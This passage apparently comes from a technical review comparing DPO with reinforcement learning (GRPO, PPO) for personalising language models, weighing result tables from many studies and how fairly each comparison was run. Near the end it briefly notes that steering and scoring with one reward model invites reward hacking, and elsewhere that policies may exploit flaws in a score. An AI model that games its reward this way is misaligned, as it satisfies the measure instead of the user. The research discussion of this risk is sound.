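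GRPO won some comparisons by a wide margin. With Gemma-2B on KGRec, GRPO scored 0.560 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, and GDPO scored 0.251. On Goodreads, the scores were 0.553 and 0.401. Wang and colleagues conclude that off-policy training performs poorly on this kind of task.

The choice of measure makes a great difference, though. For these tasks, the paper describes GRPO's reward as based on ROUGE, and cosine similarity as an additional measure. With Gemma-2B, the two methods are nearly tied on cosine similarity in all three tasks, never more than 0.004 apart:

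| Gemma-2B | ROUGE-1: GDPO | ROUGE-1: GRPO | Cosine: GDPO | Cosine: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personas | 0.530 | 0.604 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| Goodreads | 0.401 | 0.553 | 0.529 | 0.533 |
| KGRec | 0.251 | 0.560 | 0.309 | 0.307 |

With Qwen3-8B, GRPO also leads on cosine similarity, by 0.057 for the invented personas and 0.075 on Goodreads, so its advantage extends beyond the score it was trained on. But much of the gap in the main results may come from its training to match the reference's words.

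Goodreads is also an odd test of personalisation. The dataset has no user profiles, so Wang and colleagues treat the star rating as the user's group and put it in the prompt. So the task is to write a three-star or five-star review. Two people with different tastes who both gave a book three stars count as the same kind of user.

### What the comparisons hold equal

A fair test of the two methods would give them the same information about users and the same standard for a good answer. None of the three head-to-head comparisons fully does this.

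| Study | Source of the offline method's training data | Source of the reinforcement signal | Overlap between reward and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Pairs of answers by five other models | The policy's own answers, scored by a reward model | Similar questions, but a different model as judge |
| Zhao and colleagues | ALOE's fixed training data | Live conversations with a simulated user, true profiles and a judge | Same simulated user and same judging prompt |
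| Wang and colleagues | Pairs for each cluster, of unstated origin | The policy's own answers, scored against a reference text | Same overlap measures |

Zhu and colleagues come closest. A Bradley-Terry reward model and DPO can both learn from the same preference pairs, so PPO's main extra resource was the chance to score its own answers, which should matter if the argument for reinforcement learning is right. But the DPO model learned entirely from answers that other models wrote, so it could learn which of two unfamiliar answers was better without learning much about the faults in its own.

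DPO's starting point is also unclear, because Zhu and colleagues state that PPO began from the SFT model but don't say where DPO began. If DPO began from the original 7B model, it improved the win rate from 31.2 to 37.6. If it began from the SFT model, it did not improve the win rate, which would suggest a problem with the preference pairs or the settings and not just a plateau.

DPO's results can depend heavily on the choice of pairs. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compares two kinds of rejected answer when training models to write book reviews in a particular user's style. DPO raised ROUGE-1 from 0.308 to 0.332 when the rejected answers were generated by a language model, and to 0.360, more than twice the gain, when they were real reviews by other users. The paper also tests IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on two review-writing tasks and finds no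 consistent improvement over plain DPO. A weak DPO baseline may therefore improve more with better pairs than with a better loss.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison gave reinforcement learning much more help than DPO. RLPA was trained with the same simulated user that appeared in the test, and its reward came from the same judging prompt, though GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and GPT-4o in the test. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators 87% of the time on 300 replies from training, so its standard is not arbitrary. But RLPA could learn from thousands of conversations which replies this judge scored highly, while DPO had only a fixed dataset.

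The DPO model was also too weak, by the paper's own results, to represent the method well. The same 3B model with no extra training, prompted to criticise and revise its replies, scored 52.4 on the standard test, which is better than either version of the DPO model's score.

Wang and colleagues gave GRPO and P-GRPO the most direct advantage by rewarding them with the same ROUGE measures that decided most of the comparison. They also searched systematically for good settings for these two reinforcement learning methods, but describe no equivalent search for GDPO. They had language models judge the texts too, but only to compare P-GRPO with GRPO, so the judging did not check how either method compared with GDPO. Amirizaniani and colleagues likewise used the same judge model and user-specific criteria for both reward and test.

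Training a model on the same measure used to test it is sensible if a company knows exactly what its users want and can score it reliably, and reinforcement learning makes this easy. But real users rarely provide such a score, and the appended notes in Zhu and colleagues' experiment show what can happen when the score is only an approximation.

Preference pairs may suit some tasks poorly. *Rank-GRPO* (2025) trains models to recommend ranked lists of items in conversation, and reports that its reinforcement learning method outperforms both DPO and S-DPO, a variant that compares one preferred item with several rejected ones. The paper's explanation is that it is hard to judge which of two ranked lists is better overall, whereas a reward can credit each item at its position. The same difficulty arises with long conversations and sequences of searches, where a single preference covers many separate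 decisions.

None of the three studies reports training DPO on the policy's own answers, with PPO's reward model choosing the better one in each pair and new pairs generated as the policy improves. If DPO still fell well behind under those conditions, its loss would probably be the cause. If it caught up, the advantage of reinforcement learning would come from the answers and scores it was trained on.

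## The case that DPO works when its pairs fit the user

The weak DPO results in the last section may be due more to the training pairs than to the loss. DPO compares two texts, and a model can lower the loss by learning anything that reliably separates the preferred text from the rejected one. Suppose Ana prefers a detailed, accurate answer about vaccines to a short one that contains an error. This pair trains the model for accuracy at least as much as for depth, and Ben would have made the same choice. If both answers are accurate and differ only in depth, the pair carries information about Ana, provided the prompt also includes something about her.

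Researchers who take this view keep the DPO loss, or a close variant, and change the preference pairs. Some add a description of the user to each pair, and others change how they choose the two answers.

### Inferring who would prefer each answer

Most preference datasets record which answer people chose but not why. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) give a language model a question and two answers, and ask it to describe, in one sentence, someone who would prefer the first. They then swap the answers and ask again, which produces one persona for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer. If the chosen answer is long and the rejected one short, the persona for the rejected answer might be a direct person who wants concise information.

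Llama-3.1-405B, which wrote the training personas, described someone who would prefer the intended answer 91% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. GPT-4o agreed with three PhD students on 90% of a sample. The personas for rejected answers were only about 6 percentage points less accurate than those for chosen answers. The students found both kinds plausible but thought that the personas for rejected answers would apply to somewhat fewer people, which means that many rejected answers suit a smaller group.

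Balepur and colleagues then trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B with the chosen answer's persona in the prompt, first by SFT and then by DPO. The largest dataset had fewer than 1,000 DPO pairs. An open judge model, Prometheus, compared answers in both orders, and an answer won only if Prometheus picked it both times. The table shows results on personalisation, as percentages of comparisons against the 8B model prompted with a few examples and no personas. BeaverTails contains questions on sensitive topics, and Mnemonic contains memory aids for vocabulary.

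| Method, with personas | BeaverTails: wins | BeaverTails: losses | Mnemonic: wins | Mnemonic: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 58.5 | 17.7 | 41.1 | 28.4 |
| SFT | 37.7 | 32.8 | 43.6 | 15.9 |
| DPO | 78.0 | 2.2 | 78.2 | 5.5 |

DPO performs much better than SFT here, whereas the two performed equally well in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Not all of DPO's advantage comes from the personas, since DPO without them also beat the few-shot model on BeaverTails, winning 49.5% of comparisons and losing 18.0%.

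A stronger baseline is a DPO model trained without personas but given one in the prompt at test time, as an ordinary instruction. Against this model, DPO trained with personas won 45.8% of comparisons on personalisation and lost 26.7%, averaged over three datasets. Balepur and colleagues also combine personalisation and quality in one measure, where 0 means parity and 100 means winning every comparison that was not a tie. The persona-trained model scored about 13 on personas inferred from chosen answers and about 23 on those inferred from rejected answers. Ordinary DPO already learns majority tastes, so personas that describe those tastes add less.

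The third dataset, which contains dialogues from Anthropic, weakens this result. About a fifth of the outputs repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. With those removed, ordinary DPO led by 10 to 12 points on the combined measure for common personas, but still trailed by 14 to 20 points for uncommon ones.

Eight students also wrote 144 personas of their own and rated the answers they received. They found the persona-trained model significantly more personalised on BeaverTails questions and slightly more so on the Anthropic ones.

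An experiment in the appendix resembles the case of Ana and Ben. It trains on both personas using flipped pairs, so that the chosen answer wins for one and the rejected answer wins for the other. On the Anthropic dialogues, the model's wins on personalisation against DPO without personas rose from 55.8% to 70.6%, but its losses on quality rose from 49.4% to 69.8%. The combined measure fell on all three datasets. Balepur and colleagues suspect that DPO picks up the faults that made most people reject the rejected answers. If so, flipped pairs are useful only when both answers are good, as they are for Ana and Ben, and existing datasets can't be relied on to supply such pairs.

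Lee, Park and colleagues had already trained models on descriptions of users in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024), which puts the user's preferences in the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They trained versions of their model, Janus, with DPO and with ORPO. GPT-4 wrote the tailored answers, as Balepur and colleagues point out, so the approach depends on a teacher that already personalises well. Inferring personas from human choices does not require such a teacher.

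### A few past choices in the prompt

Many users will never write a persona, but most will have made some choices. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts up to eight of a user's labelled pairs in the prompt, followed by a new question. The method, few-shot preference optimisation, treats each user as a small learning problem and trains the model to solve new ones quickly. It works with DPO, but the main results use IPO. Both losses stay the same, except that they are conditioned on the user's past choices. If Ana and Ben rank two answers to the new question in opposite orders, the model can predict each ranking only from that user's past choices.

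No public dataset had enough choices per person, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences. Much of their work went into making the pairs fit the users. The personas were too vague at first. When GPT-4o was asked repeatedly which of two answers a persona would prefer, its labels had an average entropy of 0.64 nats, equivalent to a 66–34 split. They had GPT-4o add a detail to the persona whenever its labels for a pair were inconsistent, and the entropy fell to 0.13 nats, equivalent to about 97–3. They also varied the answers by listing several viewpoints on a question and writing an answer from each.

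The largest test, Roleplay, uses 1,500 invented people. GPT-4o, with access to the true persona, compared each answer with one that the original Llama-3.2-3B model produced without any information about the user.

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | none | 72.4 |
| Few-shot prompting | past choices | 63.2 |
| Few-shot SFT | past choices | 62.8 |
| FSPO with DPO | past choices | 81.3 |
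| FSPO with IPO | past choices | 82.6 |
| FSPO with IPO and an inferred description | past choices | 90.3 |
| Prompting with the true persona | full persona | 90.9 |

With the same past choices in the prompt, training with either preference loss beat SFT by almost 20 points. This is good evidence against the claim that DPO-style training can do little more than SFT. But IPO with no information about the user beat the original model 72.4% of the time, so about two thirds of FSPO's lead over that model could come from writing better answers for everyone.

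The ablations also support this. FSPO's win rate was 65.7% with one past choice in the prompt, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, so it needed more than four to do better than IPO with none. Halving each user's training data lowered the win rate to 78.3%, and cutting it to a tenth lowered it to 70.1%. These experiments varied the amount of data but not the consistency of the labels, so they don't show how much the work on the personas contributed.

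The description in the second-last row of results is a paragraph about the user that the model writes before answering. Singh and colleagues trained this step by sampling descriptions from the model itself and preferring those closer to the true persona. This made the pairs on-policy, but ranking them required a closeness score that real users' data would not provide.

Across the paper's three domains, the win rate with synthetic users averaged 87%. Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people online, who labelled some pairs and then judged answers to 11 new questions. The participants preferred FSPO to the original model 68.2% of the time and to an SFT model 72.3% of the time, or roughly 70% overall. This is unusually direct evidence that training on synthetic preferences carries over to real users. But this study did not include the IPO model that ignores the user, which was the strongest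 unpersonalised model in the synthetic test, so some of the 70% may again reflect better general quality rather than personalisation.

A test on PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences, avoids this problem by using the trained model to rank answers. Given a new user's past choices, FSPO's implicit reward ranked the answer that user preferred higher in 82.8% of comparisons. IPO without those choices did so in 61.7%. The past choices clearly helped here, though ranking two finished answers is easier than writing one.

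### Summarising the user before training

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a version of these benchmarks in which a user's past choices, given as labelled pairs, filled about 3,000 tokens of the prompt. Its system uses one model to summarise the user's record and another to write answers. GRPO trains the summariser, and DPO then trains the answering model.

The two stages share an objective. The summariser's reward is the negative of the DPO loss on one of the user's pairs, computed with the summary in the answering model's prompt. If a summary of Ana's record makes the detailed answer more probable relative to the short one, the loss falls and the reward rises. A summary that would fit anyone gets little reward. Training had no length penalty, but it shortened the summaries for ELIX, a test of explanations at different educational levels, from 536 tokens to 53.

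The following win rates are measured against the untrained answering model. The loss and the preference data stay the same, and only the description of the user changes.

| What the DPO model has in its prompt | ELIX | Reviews | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices in full | 56.1 | 89.5 | 38.7 |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 40.4 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Summary from the GRPO-trained summariser | 64.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 |

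On each test, the best description beats the worst by more than 20 points. This supports the general claim that how well DPO works depends on what accompanies its pairs, although reinforcement learning produced the best descriptions here.

The 38.7 in the table is hard to reconcile with *FSPO*, where DPO scored 81.3 on Roleplay with the same base model and the same kind of prompt. Singh and colleagues ran a round of SFT before preference training, and their Roleplay dataset has about 360,000 examples. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 and describe no SFT round. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because FSPO still scored 70.1 with a tenth of its data. Since two runs of nominally the same method can differ by more than 40 points, a single weak DPO baseline is little evidence about the method.

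Chen and colleagues also measured whether training moved the model's probabilities towards the answer the user preferred. On Roleplay, with past choices included in full, it did so for 65.3% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The model had learned something about users' rankings, but GPT-4o usually chose the untrained model's answers over the trained model's.

### Choosing pairs by their expected benefit

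*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, by Jin, Zhu and colleagues, argues most explicitly that the problem lies in the pairs. It concerns writing in a user's style, where the data usually contain one real text for each prompt and no rejected alternative, so the pairs have to be constructed.

A simple way to build preference pairs is to use the user's real text as the preferred response and a random sample from the base model as the rejected one. When Jin and colleagues did this with LLaMA2-7B, DPO did worse than SFT on three of four tasks. A real abstract differs from a random sample in many ways, most of them unrelated to the author's style. The model had also already been trained on the real texts during SFT.

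Their alternative, GAP-DPO, draws ten candidate texts for each prompt from the SFT model and scores each one against the user's real text. It then selects the pair whose DPO update should raise the expected score most.

To derive the rule, write $q$ for an answer's score and $g$ for the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in which the parameters must move to make it more likely. Plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected answers. A DPO update moves the parameters along

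$$\beta\,\sigma(-\hat z)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

where $\hat z$ is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. An estimate of the direction that raises the expected score, based on these two answers alone, is $q^+g^+ + q^-g^-$. The inner product of the two directions estimates the gain from a small update. If the gradients are nearly perpendicular and of similar length, with squared length $C$, the gain simplifies to

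$$\delta \approx C\beta\,\sigma(-\hat z)\,(q^+ - q^-)$$

The last factor is the utility gap, the difference in score between the two answers. The factor $\sigma(-\hat z)$ is the weight DPO gives any pair, and it is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every $\hat z$ would be zero. The method therefore allows $\hat z$ to come from an earlier or auxiliary model.

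Suppose one pair of candidates for Ana has a utility gap of 0.30, but the model already ranks it correctly with $\hat z = 2$. Under the rule, the pair's value is $0.12 \times 0.30 = 0.036$. Another pair has a gap of only 0.20, but the model ranks it in the wrong order, with $\hat z = -1$. Its value is $0.73 \times 0.20 = 0.146$, so GAP-DPO selects the second pair.

Perpendicular gradients are a strong assumption for two answers to the same question, because such answers often share many words. The appendix relaxes the assumption to a limit on the gradients' correlation, but its result guarantees only small local improvements.

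The table gives ROUGE-1 scores against what the user wrote. DICE, an earlier method, pairs the model's own samples that have the highest and lowest implicit rewards.

| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| DPO, random rejected answers | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DICE | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
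| GAP-DPO, utility gap only | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| GAP-DPO, utility gap and model error | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Every row except SFT uses the standard DPO loss. On abstracts, changing the pairs moved DPO from 0.118 below SFT to 0.081 above it, a larger improvement than most new loss functions can produce.

Including the model's error in the rule adds little. It improved on the plain utility gap by 0.003 or less on three tasks and by 0.013 on headlines, so simply taking the best and worst of ten samples gives nearly the whole benefit. DICE more than recovered the loss on abstracts, finishing above SFT without using the score, although CoPE, which also selects by implicit reward, reached only 0.236 there.

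GAP-DPO is tested on ROUGE, the same measure used to select its training pairs. This favours a method that trains directly for word overlap, though it isn't leakage, because the real texts in the test are new. The GRPO results of Wang and colleagues have the same weakness. GAP-DPO also beat SFT on all four tasks on METEOR, a related measure that wasn't used to select the pairs. On book reviews, however, plain DPO scored higher than GAP-DPO on METEOR, 0.314 to 0.299.

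Drawing and scoring new candidates after every pass over the data gave no clear improvement over keeping the original pairs. If fresh answers from the current policy were essential, as the argument for reinforcement learning holds, this change should have helped. The test is limited because word overlap is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and fresh answers matter most when the policy is exploiting flaws in the score.

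### Whether a different loss would have helped

Jin and colleagues settled on standard DPO after trying four of its variants on Amazon reviews:

| Loss | Films and TV: ROUGE-1 | Films and TV: ROUGE-L | CDs and vinyl: ROUGE-1 | CDs and vinyl: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.355 | 0.154 | 0.371 | 0.165 |
| KTO | 0.352 | 0.156 | 0.364 | 0.166 |
| ORPO | 0.345 | 0.153 | 0.354 | 0.164 |
| CPO | 0.320 | 0.137 | 0.359 | 0.159 |
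| IPO | 0.252 | 0.117 | 0.161 | 0.089 |

KTO and ORPO come close to DPO, and KTO is marginally ahead on ROUGE-L, which rewards matching word order. IPO does far worse than everything else. The paper gives $\beta = 1$ for its main DPO runs, but no settings for the variants and no search for good ones. (For CPO, it even cites constrained policy optimisation, an unrelated algorithm with the same initials.)

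IPO is especially easy to handicap in this way because $\beta$ fixes its target, the gap of $1/(2\beta)$ between the two log-ratios. With $\beta = 1$ the target is 0.5, which is tiny for a text of several hundred tokens. Singh and colleagues tried five values and recommend 0.005, for which the target is 100. Chen and colleagues also searched over $\beta$, and repeated their ELIX experiment with IPO. The studies that report a search found little difference between the losses:

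| Study and task | Measure | DPO | IPO | Reported search over β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection*, films and TV | ROUGE-1 | 0.355 | 0.252 | none |
| *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection*, CDs and vinyl | ROUGE-1 | 0.371 | 0.161 | none |
| Singh and colleagues, Roleplay | Win rate | 81.3 | 82.6 | for IPO |
| Chen and colleagues, ELIX | Win rate | 64.0 | 64.0 | yes |

IPO's poor results on Amazon reviews probably come from its settings. FSPO's 1.3-point advantage for IPO is no more reliable, because the search it reports covers IPO but not DPO. None of these results suggests that switching between these losses would improve personalisation as much as better pairs or a better description of the user would.

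### Asking the user about the right pairs

GAP-DPO can construct any number of pairs because a formula scores them. When the user has to label the pairs, each label takes time and patience. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* with MPG-DPO, a form of online DPO in which the model keeps generating new answers and the user keeps comparing them.

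Automatic checks, which need little compute, score each answer on several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Each choice then reveals a trade-off that the user accepted. Suppose Ana once gave up 0.1 of clarity for 0.3 of accuracy, and another time gave up 0.1 of accuracy for 0.2 of clarity. MPG-DPO assumes that she would also accept any positive combination of these trades. For example, 1.8 times the first trade plus 0.4 times the second gives a gain of 0.5 in accuracy for a loss of 0.1 in clarity. If two new answers differ by that trade, there is no need to ask her which she prefers. If they differ by a gain of only 0.2 in accuracy for the same loss of clarity, asking her would teach the model something, because neither that trade nor its reverse is such a combination.

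At each step the method discards answers that her past choices rule out, then shows her the pair on which the remaining evidence conflicts most. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the proportion of questions about answers already ruled out shrinks towards zero. They report that MPG-DPO outperformed strong alternatives across several families of models with the same number of questions. Because the update is ordinary DPO, the improvement comes from better pairs.

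The approach needs the automatic scores to capture what the user cares about. If Ana's choices depend on tone but no check measures it, the method may treat a question as settled when it isn't.

### What an equal comparison would need

These studies show that poor pairs or a poor description of the user can make DPO look much worse than it is. They give much less evidence on whether DPO with good pairs would perform as well as reinforcement learning. Balepur and colleagues compare DPO with SFT and prompting. Singh and colleagues add other personalisation methods, but do not run PPO or GRPO on the answers. The methods compared with GAP-DPO all use SFT or DPO.

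*POPI* uses GRPO only to train the summariser. With the answering model left untrained, the GRPO summaries won 63.8% on ELIX, 81.0% on reviews and 55.4% on Roleplay. Training the answering model with DPO instead, and leaving the summariser untrained, won 40.4%, 65.2% and 53.5%. The GRPO run did better on all three, though barely on Roleplay. Since the two runs train different parts of the system, they can't show which method would train the answering model better.

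GAP-DPO offers the easiest way to compare DPO fairly with GRPO. Like GRPO, it starts by sampling a group of answers from the model and scoring them all. GRPO would use all ten scores, while GAP-DPO keeps two answers and discards the size of the gap between their scores once it has chosen them. A fair test would start both methods from the same SFT model, give them the same scores so that they have equal information about the user, and evaluate them with a separate measure. GAP-DPO's success already makes the distinction between DPO and reinforcement learning less clear, because its better pairs are the model's own answers, ranked by an external score.

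## The case that the training method is not the main problem

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, doubt that personalisation depends mainly on how developers train the model, a view shared by advocates of DPO and of reinforcement learning. They argue that the usual tests of personalisation don't measure what a model writes, and that putting a few of the user's own examples in the prompt works better than learning a personal reward, at least for models with 3 billion parameters or more. If they are right, a company serving Ana and Ben should focus more on finding good examples of what each of them likes than on choosing an algorithm.

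Rezk and colleagues consider it too expensive to train a separate policy for every user by reinforcement learning. They keep one model frozen and let each user's reward model steer it, a technique called reward-guided decoding. At each step, the system takes the frozen model's most probable next tokens and picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(v\mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v\mid x, y_{<t})$$

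where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $r_u$ is the user's reward and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose the next word in an answer to Ana could be a technical term, with a log-probability of −1.0, or a plain word, with −0.5, and her reward model scores them 0.8 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are −0.2 and −0.3, and the technical term wins. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they are −0.92 and −0.48, and the plain word wins, however accurate the reward model is.

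The personal reward models came from four published methods and a simple baseline. The published methods, LoRE, PReF, PAL and VPL, describe each user with a short list of numbers. The baseline, MPU, trains a small network for each user. The study also included P-DPO, a version of DPO that learns a few artificial tokens for each user and puts them at the start of the prompt. P-DPO was the only method that trained the policy, and it doesn't use reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether in-prompt examples would beat PPO or GRPO.

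### Ranking answers and writing them

Researchers usually test a personal reward model on held-out preference pairs, counting how often it scores the user's preferred answer higher. Rezk and colleagues compared this accuracy with policy accuracy, the share of pairs that the full decoding score ranks correctly. On summaries of Reddit posts, Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.08 and 0.31 for three sizes of model. At 0.31, the two measures agree on which of two methods is better roughly 65% of the time, and at 0.08 only 54%.

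LoRE kept nearly all its accuracy, scoring 83% as a reward model and 81% when steering. MPU fell from 77% to between 50% and 55%, below the frozen model's 62% to 65% without steering.

Part of this drop may come from the scoring rule. The paper divides the frozen model's log-probability by the answer's length, but sums the steered score over all tokens without dividing. Since log-probabilities are negative, the steered score tends to favour the shorter answer, whichever the user prefers. The correlations are also imprecise, because only eight methods have both scores.

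On PRISM, the dataset of real people's preferences, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29, and a single reward model trained on all users' pooled data was more accurate than any personal one. It led 77.9% to 74.3% on a test with one pair per user, and 64.5% to 62.7% on the full test set.

Even perfect policy accuracy would not guarantee good writing. A model might correctly rank Ana's detailed answer above the short one, giving them probabilities of 2% and 1%, but put the other 97% on answers that suit nobody in particular. In Chen and colleagues' Roleplay result, training improved the model's rankings, but GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers.

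### Comparing the model's text with the user's

To test writing directly, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. The preferred answer is the author's own title, and the rejected one is the title of a different paper with a similar abstract. The model also writes its own title, and ROUGE measures its overlap with the author's. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5. In the last two rows, the prompt includes eight of the user's past examples.

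| Method | Reward-model accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, no information about the user | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRE | 65.6 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRE-Alt | 85.0 | 35.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Most similar examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

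The pooled reward model and LoRE differ by almost 20 points in accuracy, but the titles generated with them score the same at every model size. LoRE-Alt, a variant with a different training schedule, is as accurate as the pooled model but leads to much worse titles. At 7B, including similar examples in the prompt scores about 3 points higher than using the best reward model. Below 3B, this method does no better than the reward models, and at 0.5B it scores lower than the frozen model.

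The scores may be identical because the reward models hardly changed the text. Rezk and colleagues chose the reward weight $\lambda$ partly to keep the text fluent and close to the author's, and if the weight is small enough, any two reward models will produce similar titles. If so, the result is a sound criticism of reward-guided decoding but weak evidence about a policy trained on the same rewards for thousands of steps.

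P-DPO scores 40.7 at every model size, and its other figures are also identical across sizes, so Rezk and colleagues apparently ran it only once, perhaps at 0.5B, the size of the reward models. At 0.5B, it scores slightly higher than putting examples in the prompt. Prompting with examples scores 48.9 at 7B, but there is no proper DPO result at that size to compare it with.

Pref-LaMP also has weaknesses as a test of personalisation. A reward model can usually pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without knowing anything about the author, which is probably why the pooled model reaches 85%. ROUGE compares each new title with the one the author published, although the author might have been equally happy with others. The retrieved examples come from the author's most similar papers, so some of the gain may come from repeated subject words. At 7B, random examples by the same author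 improved on the frozen model by 2.0 points, and similar ones by 3.4.

Nevertheless, comparing generated texts with what users wrote avoids a worse problem. Any study that uses the same reward model both to steer generation and to evaluate the results is open to reward hacking. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had steered above the frozen model's 99.9% of the time, but the gain in ROUGE-1 was 0.5 points at 7B.

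### How much users disagree

The value of personalisation also depends on the data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement. In TL;DR, which has human ratings of summaries, at least 30% of users dissent from the majority on 27% of pairs. In Personal-LLM, whose users are simulated by existing reward models, some users dissent on 87% of pairs, but at least 30% do so on only 16%. In P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built around opposite tastes, at least 30% dissent on 98% of pairs. The table shows how often five of the methods ranked held-out pairs correctly when trained on the most data available.

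| Method | TL;DR | Personal-LLM | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 64 | 74 | 49 |
| Shared reward model with the user's ID in the prompt | 61 | 72 | 50 |
| Separate reward model for each user | 62 | 86 | 80 |
| Shared reward model with a learned description of each user | 68 | 88 | 86 |
| Language model with three past choices in the prompt | 49 | 51 | 48 |

The four reward models score within 7 points of one another on TL;DR but are up to 37 points apart on P-SOUPS. All methods will therefore look alike when tested on data where users mostly agree, even if some are better.

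The second and fourth rows support the view that the training method is secondary. The reward models in both rows learn from the same labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the main difference is how they represent the user. On P-SOUPS, this difference raised accuracy from chance to 86%.

The last row is evidence against in-prompt examples, which did no better than guessing on any dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their 7B model, apparently LLaMA-2, which dates from 2023. Rezk and colleagues' newer 7B model ranked 75% of Pref-LaMP pairs correctly with examples in its prompt, though those pairs are easier.

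Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability that reaches 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. They started with a reward model that judged 92% of safety comparisons and 84% of reasoning comparisons correctly, and trained it further on each dataset. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate models for each user scored 82% and 77%, but the pooled model, which does not personalise at all, dropped to 70% and 58%. The pooled model also lost more than the separate models on Personal-LLM. The loss seems to come from further training on these labels, and contradictory labels may make it worse. These tests cover only reward models, so they measure how well a model judges safety, not how safe a policy's answers are.

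### Preferences that change with the situation

A profile that says Ana "prefers detail" would be accurate and still lead to the wrong answer when she wants something short on the bus. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this problem with a benchmark of 756 simulated histories. In one, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The model sees eight earlier conversations, in which the user revealed such preferences through feedback, and then a new request. The model has to state the preference that applies and write a suitable answer.

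All ten models tested did poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at stating the preference, with an F1 score of 55.8. F1 combines how much of the true preference the model found with how much of its guess was right. The score rose to 76.3 when the prompt contained only the relevant conversations. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst guesses, 86% were preferences from the wrong context.

Writing improved in the same way. GPT-4o scored DeepSeek-R1's answers 7.7 out of 10 with the full history, 9.0 with only the relevant conversations and 9.7 with the preference stated outright. It scored its own answers 6.5, 7.8 and 9.2. Both models could already write what the user wanted once they knew what it was, which is good evidence that information was what they lacked. Models that were better at inferring preferences also tended to write better answers, with a correlation of 0.76, whereas ranking accuracy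 on Pref-LaMP had no useful relation to writing quality. A model that has stated the right preference in words can follow it as an instruction, which a correct ranking doesn't provide.

However, every preference that Kim and colleagues supplied was the right one to follow. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) requires models to judge whether a preference applies. Each of its 1,227 test pairs places the same stored preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. For example, a user who thinks only mouth-numbing food is worth ordering asks what to order at a noodle place. The preference should guide the answer if the user is eating alone, but not if the person sharing the bowl has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce.

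Eight recent models first chose among four replies and then wrote their own. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model chose the right reply in both situations, and the percentage in which it used the preference in both written answers.

| Model | Both choices right | Both written answers right | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
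| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

Here the gap between choosing and writing appears within the same pairs of situations. Even when a model had chosen the correct reply in both situations, it used the preference in both of its own answers 72% to 92% of the time. In one example, the stored preference was for hand-poured coffee, but the user had only enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended ordinary drip coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and walk to another shop.

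A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without applying, helped some models more than others. GPT-6 Astra's rate of using the preference in both answers fell from 71.0% to 54.0%, but Kimi K3's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rates rose slightly.

The exact percentages need some caution. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored the written answers, and nobody checked its scores against human judgements. It counted implicit reliance on a preference as use. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, though some users might find such answers helpful.

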